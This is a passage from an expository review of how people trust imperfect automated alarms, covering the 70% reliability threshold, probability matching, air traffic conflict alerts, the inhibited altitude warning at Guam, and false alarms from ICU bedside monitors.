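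According to system-wide trust theory, people who work with several automated aids tend to trust or distrust them as a group. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) applied the theory to a simulated aviation task and reported that false alarms and misses from one aid can reduce compliance with the other aids and reliance on them.

Distrust that spreads from one alarm to another is sometimes justified. If two alarms share a sensor or were put in by the same careless installer, the failures of one are evidence about the other. The distrust is a mistake when the alarms share only a panel. In either case, an engineer who tests an alarm by itself will overestimate how readily people will respond to it once it is installed among worse ones. Repairing or removing the worst alarm in a cockpit might improve the response to a good alarm more than any improvement to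 the good alarm itself.

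## How reliable a warning must be to help

Some warning systems make so many errors that their users would do better without them. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. Researchers still use this figure as a rule of thumb, but it rests on less evidence than its popularity suggests.

### The 70% estimate

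Wickens and Dixon drew on 20 studies for 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method in detail but gives the number of studies as 16. To qualify, a study had to let people see all the raw data the aid used, include an unaided condition, use participants who knew the aid could be wrong, and give enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.

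Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. (A few scored 2 or −2, in studies that tested several levels of reliability.) Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. That same year, Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75% and added that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

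Reliability mattered more when people had a second task. Wickens and Dixon thought this was because busy people depend even on a poor aid, since checking its judgements would take attention away from their other work.

Scoring by statistical significance is crude, since a trivial difference in a large study counts for more than a big difference in a small one. Rein and colleagues therefore redid the analysis with effect sizes. They used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, nine of them from the original synthesis, they got this line:

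d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated benefit of an aid was zero at 65% reliability, close to the original estimate. But the confidence interval now ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much aids helped.

Evidence that aids do harm was especially limited. All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, the drone article and the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

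The table of results also suggests that having a second task matters a great deal. In 19 of the comparisons, the aided task was the participants' only task, and average results were better with the aid in every one, even at 67% reliability. All the negative effects came from people who were doing several things at once. It's hard to know whether the extra work or something about the simulations that group used caused the harm.

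### What the reliability figure leaves out

An aid's reliability doesn't indicate what kind of errors it makes. Both faulty aids in the gauge experiment were 60% reliable, and the fitted line predicts a d of about −0.4 for any aid with that reliability. Rein and colleagues calculated effects of −2.2 and −2.4 on two measures for the false-alarm-prone aid. For the miss-prone aid, the effects were −1.0 and +0.4, and neither was significant.

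Whether an aid's errors are false alarms or misses may matter less when errors are few. In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) gave people a 95%-reliable aid for a simulated baggage-screening task and found no evidence that its false alarms did more harm than its misses.

Another difficulty is deciding how many correct silences to count. Wickens and colleagues apparently left them out in the eye-tracking experiment, and the drone article seems to omit them too. For one of the drone article's monitors, Rein and colleagues list a hit rate of 94%, a positive predictive value of 67% and a reliability of 64%. Those figures are consistent only if correct silences are excluded. Out of 100 failures there would be 94 hits, 6 misses and about 46 false alarms, and 94 out of 146 is 64%. The gauge experiment did include correct silences, so the regression mixes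 two measures of reliability. The reliabilities in the drone article, which supplied six of the nine negative effects, would have been much higher if they had included correct silences.

Rein and colleagues ran into the same problem when they applied their estimate to the Conflict Probe, a US air traffic control tool that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether aircraft will come too close. Engineers had tested it on thousands of simulated encounters, most of them between aircraft that were never in conflict. The tool's reliability was above the confidence interval for the crossover when Rein and colleagues counted all the correct silences, and below it when they counted none. They concluded that working controllers would have to help decide which encounters belong in the test.

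The base rate also matters. Failures occurred on half the trials in the gauge experiment, but most real dangers are rare. The table shows how the detector from the earlier worked example, set to its lower threshold, performs as danger becomes rarer. The detector is 99% reliable in every row.

| How often danger is present | True warnings per 100,000 occasions | False warnings per 100,000 occasions | Share of warnings that are true |
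|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A 70% cutoff means little for the rare dangers toward the bottom of this table. If danger is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, a system that catches 70% of dangers and warns on 30% of safe occasions will give 70 true warnings and nearly 30,000 false ones over 100,000 occasions. Operators would probably switch it off.

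The share of warnings that are true, called positive predictive value, may not make a better cutoff. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between it and how much an aid helped. In St. John and Manes's visual search task, only 23% of one aid's cues were true, but people still did much better with the aid than without it (a d of 1.0 to 1.8). They had nothing else to do, so checking a false cue probably took little more than a glance.

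### Answering only some of the alarms

Someone who can't tell which alarms are true has to choose how many to answer. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

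Matching sounds sensible, but it's usually a mistake when the alarms are indistinguishable. If q is the share of alarms that are true and s is the share a person answers at random, then:

share of correct decisions = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers 75% of them at random makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, answering 25% of them at random is also right 62.5% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time.

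Counting correct decisions treats ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one as equally bad, which they rarely are. Answering an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it's true, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a true one, exceeds the chance that it's false, multiplied by the harm of answering a false one. If alarms look alike, this comparison gives the same result for each, so the best choice is to answer all of them or none. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true one does 10 units of harm while answering a false one does 1. Over 100 alarms, answering all of them does 75 units of harm, and ignoring all of them does 250. A person who matches, answering a random 25% of alarms, will ignore about 19 of the 25 true alarms and answer about 19 of the false ones, for a total of about 206 units.

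*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even when there is no pattern to find and they have money at stake. This weakens the defence of matching as a search for patterns, which would help if true alarms tended to come in runs or at certain times. Many of the people who matched rated always choosing the likelier outcome as the better strategy once it was described to them. Matchers also scored lower on a test of the tendency to override an intuitive answer. So matching seems to be mostly a first impulse, and explaining the alternative to operators might change it.

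A person's response rate doesn't prove that they are matching. When three alarms in four are false, someone who checks the instruments and acts only on the true alarms also answers 25% of them all. People who don't check may still be able to use differences between alarms to decide which to answer. The alarms in the 1995 experiment had three levels of urgency, each with its own colour and sound, so some students may have been choosing among them.

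### How far people fall short of the best possible use

When people can see the raw data, they can combine their own judgement with the aid's. If their errors are independent and the aid shows how strong its evidence is, signal detection theory gives the best sensitivity they could achieve together:

d′ together = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

Even a very poor aid can't lower the sensitivity (d′) of someone who combines its evidence perfectly with their own. Any crossover point, below which an aid makes performance worse, must therefore come from how people actually use aids or from the attention that aids take up.

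*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal and with six simpler models. In one model, the person flips a coin whenever they disagree with the aid. In another, the person defers to the aid as often as the aid tends to be right, a form of probability matching. The table shows how well these strategies would perform for a hypothetical person who is right 80% of the time alone, assuming the person and the aid are each equally prone to both kinds of error.

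| Share of correct judgements | 60%-reliable aid | 85%-reliable aid | 96%-reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flip a coin when they disagree | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| Defer as often as the aid is right | 68% | 84% | 95% |
| Always follow the aid | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Best possible use | 81% | 91% | 97% |

An operator who defers to an aid a fixed share of the time benefits only if the aid is more accurate than the operator. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone needs an aid that is more than 80% accurate, while someone who is right 65% of the time needs one that is more than 65% accurate. This is a strong reason to doubt that any single threshold, such as 70%, applies to both novices and experts.

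In the 2017 experiments, participants judged whether images of random blue and orange dots had more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the colours were split 52 to 48. A 93%-reliable aid improved their judgements, but their sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient of the seven models. Adding an indication of how strong the aid's evidence was to its plain answer made little difference. Bartlett's thesis tried several more formats, including likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people still used the aid inefficiently.

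Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, then varied the reliability of the aid. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's judgements, but the 60% aid did not. Yet people's use of the aid was closest to the best possible at 60% and furthest from it at 96%. The table above shows why this can happen. The hypothetical person loses 1 percentage point by ignoring a 60% aid and 17 by ignoring a 96% aid, so people who give every aid too little weight will look efficient when the aid is nearly worthless.

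*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 127 participants that varied both the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the performance possible with the aid when it was most reliable and also when the task was hardest, the two conditions in which they had most to gain from help.

McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people working with a fairly sensitive aid (a d′ of 3) were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. People evidently can combine judgements better than they do with a machine, so the difficulty of combining two opinions probably doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Human partners may also be able to settle disagreements in ways that a fixed reading on a screen doesn't allow.

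These results seem to conflict with Wickens and Dixon's suggestion that people depend too much on poor aids. A second task may explain the difference, because someone who is also flying a simulated aircraft has a reason to save effort by copying the aid. Participants who only looked at dots could give each image their full attention and had little reason to copy the aid.

### How responses change with experience

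Most of these experiments report averages over a whole session, which hide what people learn during it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, divided a session into quarters. Their 41 students kept a drifting circle on a target while also looking for people in sets of four photographs. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" on each of 100 trials. Its "danger" alarms were correct 70% of the time and its "safe" messages 84% of the time, but students had to learn these rates from feedback after each trial.

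Schuler and Yang measured how often students followed the aid without looking at the photographs. They call this blind compliance after an alarm and blind reliance after a "safe" message.

| | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | 29% | 54% |
| Blind reliance | 44% | 65% |
| Tracking score | 156 | 202 |
| Detection score | 102 | 99 |

Few individual students were probability matching, although the group averages moved toward the aid's actual accuracy, as matching would predict. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students complied blindly with either more than 90% of alarms or fewer than 10%, in almost equal numbers, so few students were near the average of 54%. Any study that infers matching from a group's average could be mistaken for the same reason, although Bliss and colleagues did classify individuals.

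Schuler and Yang describe the students with very low blind compliance as disusing the aid. That seems too strong, because a student who looks at the photographs after every alarm also has a blind compliance of zero and may be using the alarm as a prompt to check. Experience improved the students' tracking but not their detection. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary practice with the joystick, but the students also spent more of their time on the tracking display (94% by the end, up from 89%).

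In the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled results from other experiments and found a similar sensitivity to accuracy. Blind compliance was about 7 percentage points higher when the share of true alarms was 10 points higher, and blind reliance was about 9 points higher for the same difference in the share of correct silences. People also checked the raw data more often when the aid was less accurate. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adapted to alarms and silences separately, as they should according to Meyer's analysis, whereas Wiczorek and colleagues had found that inaccurate alarms also reduced reliance. Trial-by-trial feedback may have helped Schuler's participants respond to the two separately. Participants who were given figures for the aid's accuracy adjusted only slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

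Outside the laboratory, operators rarely get feedback on whether an alarm was true. Those who ignore an alarm may never find out, and those who answer every alarm learn little about which ones were necessary if responding removes the danger.

### Noticing that an aid has become less reliable

An aid can also become less reliable after people have learned how far to trust it, for instance because a sensor wears out. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how large a drop people notice. Sixty participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and nobody told participants which. Over the next 100 trials, they checked the aid's outputs and pressed a button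 if they thought it had become less reliable.

Tan and colleagues estimated how far an aid's reliability had to drop for half of participants to have reported a decline. After 40 trials, the estimate was about 10 percentage points for both aids. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%.

Based on those figures, people seem slower to notice when a good aid deteriorates, but some participants reported a decline that hadn't happened. The probabilities below are for a typical participant after 100 trials and follow from the coefficients of Tan and colleagues' model.

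| Actual drop in reliability | Reported a decline, aid started at 75% | Reported a decline, aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the 75% aid, nearly a third of participants would report a decline that had not happened. Their threshold for reporting a decline was lower partly because they were readier to press the button. People were better at telling a real drop from none when the aid had started at 90%, perhaps because a 5-point drop from there increases its errors by half, from 10 per 100 trials to 15. The same drop from 75% increases them by only a fifth. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance to help people notice small declines. Such displays would also need to reduce false reports of decline, or operators would abandon aids whose performance had not declined.

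The participants had unusually good conditions for noticing a decline. They had just finished training that showed them the aid's normal reliability, they knew it might fall, and watching for a fall was part of their job. An operator who has other work and checks only some of the aid's judgements would probably need a larger drop or more time to notice a decline.

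## Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Many participants in the laboratory experiments were students new to the aid they were using, and ignoring a true alarm had no serious consequences. Air traffic controllers work with the same alerts for years, and ignoring a true one can lead to a collision. Frequent false alarms slowed people's responses in the laboratory. The main study of this effect in controllers' work found no sign of it, but could easily have missed a small effect. At Guam in the 1990s, officials dealt with unwanted warnings by switching most of them off.

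### What a conflict alert predicts

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, for example 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft that come closer than that have lost separation, and the FAA calls a controller's failure to prevent it an operational error. A conflict alert warns of an imminent loss of separation by marking both aircraft on the radar screen and, in some facilities, sounding an alarm.

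Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA report, describe the steps that the various alert algorithms have in common. The algorithm projects the path of each aircraft forward from its current position to a fixed look-ahead time T, and calculates the distance d(t) between the two aircraft at each moment t on the way. If D is the minimum safe distance, the rule is:

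alert if d(t) ≤ D for any t between now and T

Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 480 knots. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute. With a minimum separation of 5 miles and a look-ahead time of 75 seconds, the alert starts when they are 25 miles apart. If one of them is about to make a planned turn that keeps them well separated, the alert is false. The controller knows about the turn, but an algorithm that only extends current paths has no access to the flight plan.

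A shorter look-ahead time would prevent many of these false alarms but leave less time to act. The controller has to notice the alert, read the aircraft's altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it to the pilot, who then has to carry it out. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that all this takes at least 20 seconds and probably longer.

Controllers also get nuisance alarms about real conflicts they are already resolving. The FAA team calls both these and false alarms "nuisance alerts", and notes that controllers use "false alert" only when one of the two aircraft on the screen doesn't exist. Comparing published figures for "false" and "nuisance" alerts therefore requires checking what each study counted.

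### Radar records from five centres

Wickens and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records from five US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They published the study twice in 2009. The journal version, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58% across the centres. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports 497 alerts, of which 47% were false.

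The researchers used the radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether either aircraft changed course or altitude in response, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. If false alarms made controllers less responsive, centres with more false alarms should have had more unanswered true alerts and slower responses.

Centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers at those centres responded later. Losses of separation were no more common there. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert began, which suggests that they were finding conflicts themselves.

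Good judgement would produce this rise in unanswered alerts. Controllers who answered every true alert and no false ones would leave 28% of alerts unanswered at the centre with the fewest false alerts and 58% at the centre with the most. Only a low response rate to true alerts is evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

### How much five centres can prove

Five centres are very few for a comparison like this. If each centre counts as one data point, the correlation between its share of false alerts and its response times would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and many real effects are weaker than that.

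The study also had fairly few true alerts, about 270 of the 495, or an average of 54 per centre. If controllers respond to 90% of true alerts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for one centre's response rate and nearly 6 for the difference between two centres. The study might therefore miss a difference of 10 percentage points between two centres' response rates.

Even at the best of the five centres, more than a quarter of alerts were false. If that rate is enough to make controllers doubt an alert, all five centres might have had a cry-wolf effect of similar size, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it.

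The centres may have differed in other ways too. Crowded, complicated airspace probably produces more false alerts, and it may also keep controllers more attentive or attract more experienced ones. Either effect would hide the harm done by false alarms. Randomly assigning alert settings would rule this out, but nobody would do that with live traffic.

There are good reasons to expect false alarms to affect controllers less than they affect students monitoring a gauge. Controllers can usually check an alert by looking at the two aircraft, and in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, being able to check alarms greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. FAA rules also require controllers to evaluate every conflict alert without delay.

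In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their work. (Rice was one of Wickens's co-authors on the radar study.) They also repeat a suggestion that false alerts can sometimes improve controllers' awareness of the traffic, which is plausible when the aircraft really are near each other, since a second look at them is usually useful. But they also cite a 2010 simulation by Rovira and Parasuraman in which both false alarms and misses seriously harmed controllers' performance. Differences between centres can't explain that result, because it came from an experiment, but the simulation had less at stake than real traffic.

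### What controllers said on the radio

The FAA commissioned the report by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. In both cases, controllers apparently did not notice an alert or did not respond to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, had reached similar conclusions in 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006. These cases show that controllers sometimes fail to act on true alerts, but not how often this happens or whether earlier false alarms were the reason.

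Allendoerfer and colleagues began with 36,705 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. The five en route centres averaged about 220 an hour in their busiest hours, shared among all the controllers on duty. The team then analysed 607 conflict alerts from selected sectors and hours, mostly those with the most alerts, and transcribed what controllers said to pilots and each other from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it. They did the same for 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which alert controllers when an aircraft is too close to the ground or soon will be.

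| | En route centres | Airport-area facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts analysed | 231 | 376 |
| Conflict alerts with no response | 62% | 44% |
| Estimated share of no use to controllers | up to 87% | up to 81% |
| Altitude warnings analysed | 46 | 132 |
| Altitude warnings with no response | 91% | 61% |
| Estimated share of no use to controllers | up to 97% | up to 87% |

The higher estimates include alerts that came after the controller had already acted. Of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67% received it before the alert began. At the en route centres, 62% of alerts drew no response. Adding 67% of the other 38%, which is about 25% of all alerts, gives a total of 87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a shorter paper by the same team, gives only the lower figures of 62% and 44% as the share of conflict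 alerts that were unnecessary. The lower figures seem safer, because an alert that confirms what a controller has just done may have some value.

At the en route centres, 31% of conflict alerts lasted no longer than one radar update, about 12 seconds, which is too short for any response to take effect. Other alerts involved aircraft whose pilots had arranged their movements with controllers beforehand. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts were in this or a similar special category, such as military aircraft in airspace set aside for them. Military aircraft often fly so close together that they set off the alert for much of the flight.

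When a controller's first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for advice to a pilot about nearby traffic and 88 seconds for an instruction to change course, altitude or speed. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. A cry-wolf effect would also slow responses, and the recordings can't distinguish the two explanations. Some of these messages may also have been unrelated to the alert. The team found only three aircraft for which the first response was an instruction given after the alert and clearly meant to resolve the conflict. The median delay for those three was about 4 seconds.

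The recordings also show a weakness in how the radar study measured responses. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 91% got spoken advice or a warning about other traffic, while only 32% got an instruction that could change their path. These figures include aircraft near airports, where advice may be more common than it is en route. Radar tracks show changes of path but not advice, so Wickens and colleagues would have counted many spoken responses as no response. This needn't bias a comparison between centres, unless controllers at some centres rely on advice more than those at others.

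The two studies might not be fully independent either. Both used five en route centres, and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.

The FAA report nevertheless expresses much more concern about the effect of false alarms than the radar study does. Allendoerfer and colleagues claim that frequent nuisance alerts desensitise controllers, and say this may have contributed to the accidents that prompted the research. They base this claim on research in other fields rather than on their own data, and acknowledge that their results don't show how nuisance alerts affect controllers' performance.

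They also apply the 70% rule of thumb to conflict alerts. They argue that because more than 80% of the alerts were of no use, reliability would have to improve dramatically before anyone could conclude that the alerts significantly help controllers. But the 70% cutoff applies to reliability, not to the share of alerts that are useful. As with the Conflict Probe, counting the many pairs of aircraft that are never in conflict would greatly raise the reliability figure.

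No operational error occurred during any of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the sectors and hours that the team selected. This is reassuring, but accidents are so rare that a sample of this size could contain none. If the alerts were a random sample, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate would be about 1 in 500. At that rate, the 36,705 alerts the team started with would have included about 70 errors.

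### A conflict alert that was almost always false

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), Diack, Blundell and Li examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system produced in upper airspace over part of West Africa between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each alert and judged 313 of them false. That is 99.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 99.9% and its results section 99.99%.

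Most of the errors came from tracking aircraft rather than predicting their flight paths. In 229 cases, the system treated one aircraft as two in the same place because it failed to match the aircraft's radar signal with the position the aircraft broadcast. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft, only two false positions close together.

The other 55 false alerts each involved two aircraft that were safely separated. Diack and colleagues attribute these to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of aircraft on their list. In one example, an aircraft was leaving at 37,000 feet as another entered at 36,000 feet. The 1,000 feet between them was enough separation, but the system gave an alert once the controller closed the first aircraft's record. Controllers knew that this habit set off alerts.

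Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and 7 said they simply inhibited it.

Those 7 controllers are the clearest evidence of disuse in these studies, though their behaviour was self-reported. Diack and colleagues attribute the disuse to the high frequency of the alerts. But 315 alerts in 11 months is less than one a day for the whole airspace, compared with hundreds an hour at a busy American centre, so habituation to constant noise seems unlikely. Lost trust fits better, and would be justified, since only 2 of the 315 alerts were true.

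The survey can't show whether these controllers would miss a real conflict, because there were only two true alerts and the study recorded no incidents. The controllers also had other accurate tools, including one that used flight plans to predict conflicts further ahead. Ignoring an alert is less dangerous when another system is likely to detect the same conflict earlier. Controllers can also probably recognise at a glance an alert caused by one aircraft having two labels, so those who inhibited these alerts may still have taken a different-looking one seriously.

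### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about 3 miles short of the runway at Guam, a US territory. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The approach controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning system that should have alerted them to an aircraft flying too low, but it gave no alert because the FAA had set it to ignore nearly all the airspace around the airport.

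The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes how the FAA came to inhibit most of the warning system at Guam. When the FAA installed the system in 1990, it covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993, FAA technicians evaluated new software that inhibited warnings within 54 miles, leaving only a ring 1 mile wide at the outer edge, less than 4% of the original area. The Guam facility had asked for the change, and the FAA's regional office had approved it, as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings. It took effect in February 1995.

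The FAA then had several chances to reverse its decision to inhibit the warnings. In a July 1995 evaluation, it noted that they were inhibited but listed this only as information, so nobody had to act on it. New software installed in April 1996 kept the same setting, and another evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it. When investigators asked for documents explaining the original decision, the FAA couldn't give specific reasons for it.

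Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the warnings with settings adjusted to reduce false ones. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the investigation, controllers still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, and work to reduce them continued. So a less drastic remedy was available, at least by 1997, and the FAA carried it out quickly once the crash made it urgent.

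It is uncertain whether a working system would have saved the aircraft. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It listed the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warnings and its failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors. The investigators calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had abandoned the landing 12 seconds before impact, so even a fairly late warning might have been enough. But a controller would have had to see the warning and radio the crew, who would then have had to react. The crew heard their own ground proximity system call out their height 12 seconds before impact, but the captain did not begin to climb away until about 4 seconds before impact.

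Official explanations for the inhibition also differ. The NTSB report describes it as a way to reduce false or nuisance warnings, while the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the same accident, attributes it to "reliability concerns". The fix may be better data for false warnings but a different threshold for nuisance warnings.

The Guam case is consistent with the radar study, because no controller there ignored an alert from the inhibited system. The loss of trust, if it can be called that, led technicians and managers to change a setting, which left every controller at the facility without the warning. A study of how controllers respond to alerts can't detect this kind of disuse, because the alerts never appear. It may also be more dangerous than individual distrust, because it removes even the unusual alarms that a sceptical controller might still have heeded.

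After the crash, the FAA checked the altitude warnings at all 193 sites that had them. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adjusted the settings for a newly installed radar. Test flights found another inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA had not known about. Allendoerfer and colleagues also mention a 1990s accident investigation which found that someone at one facility had muffled the altitude warning speaker with paper and masking tape.

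The NTSB and the FAA's researchers reached somewhat different conclusions about suppressing warnings. In 2000, the NTSB recommended that the FAA shrink the areas where altitude warnings are inhibited. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to improve the suppression functions and encourage controllers to use them, because they thought distraction from so many nuisance alerts might be more dangerous. They noted that controllers were reluctant to suppress an alert because they feared being blamed for a later accident.

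They proposed letting controllers suppress an alert temporarily, as with a snooze button. The alert would return automatically if, for example, the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later, or if the time to the predicted loss of separation had fallen from 75 seconds to 45. Controllers could not suppress alerts that were already that urgent when they first appeared. The inhibition at Guam was also supposed to be temporary, but it had no expiry date or condition that would end it, and it lasted two and a half years.

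## Nurses and bedside monitors

A controller can usually check an alert by looking at two aircraft on a screen, but a nurse may have to leave one patient and walk to another's room to check a bedside alarm, usually to find nothing wrong. Hospitals therefore seem a likely place for a cry-wolf effect, and researchers have filmed nurses to time their responses. The evidence is mixed. At one children's hospital, a first study found slower responses after many useless alarms, but a larger study led by the same researcher did not.

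### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

Electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor displays as an electrocardiogram (ECG). Another sensor, usually on a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) divides the monitor's alarms into three kinds. A parameter alarm goes off when a vital sign stays outside set limits for a few seconds. An arrhythmia alarm goes off when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. A technical alarm indicates a problem with the equipment, such as a detached electrode.

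A parameter alarm depends on a single measurement, and even an arrhythmia alarm may use only some of the signals. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose ECG seemed to show a dangerous arrhythmia, probably because the patient was brushing their teeth or doing something similar. Blood pressure and oxygen readings showed a normal pulse throughout. One of the seven ECG leads, which record the heart from different angles, also showed a normal heartbeat, but it wasn't one of the two normally shown on the bedside screen.

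Limits on single measurements also produce many alarms because the monitor checks them so often. Suppose it checks five vital signs every 10 seconds, and each one strays outside its limits in 1 of every 1,000 checks without any danger to the patient. The monitor checks each vital sign 8,640 times a day, so it will give about 43 useless alarms a day for one patient.

According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), manufacturers deliberately set alarms to a low specificity, and therefore a high false-alarm rate, presumably to avoid missing real events.

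### One month in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every 8 minutes.

A few patients accounted for a large share of the alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm's upper limit was 130. The monitor also kept sounding an alarm for the same patient's persistent irregular rhythm. These two conditions helped set off an average of 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

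The team then checked six kinds of audible arrhythmia alarm. Four nurse scientists judged whether each alarm was true, using all seven ECG leads, the blood pressure and oxygen signals where available, and the patient's medical record. For example, an alarm for asystole (no heartbeat) was false if any lead showed a heartbeat, and true if blood pressure fell to nearly zero at the same time. Pairs of annotators independently rated the same 300 alarms and agreed on 95% of them.

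| Alarm | What it indicates | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Heart quivering instead of pumping | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Run of fast abnormal beats | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No beat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Run of abnormal beats at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 95% |
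| Ventricular bradycardia | Run of slow abnormal beats | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 89% |

One patient with a weak ECG signal produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45% of the total. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The figures may be slightly too high because annotators could count an asystole alarm as false if it lasted more than a minute and no crisis appeared in the medical record. A real emergency that nobody recorded would therefore count as a false alarm, but staff would rarely overlook a heart that had stopped for a minute.

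Many of the true alarms required no action either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment, but it accounted for a third of the alarms the team checked. The manufacturer's default for that alarm was a silent message, and the hospital had changed it to two beeps.

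### Timing nurses on video

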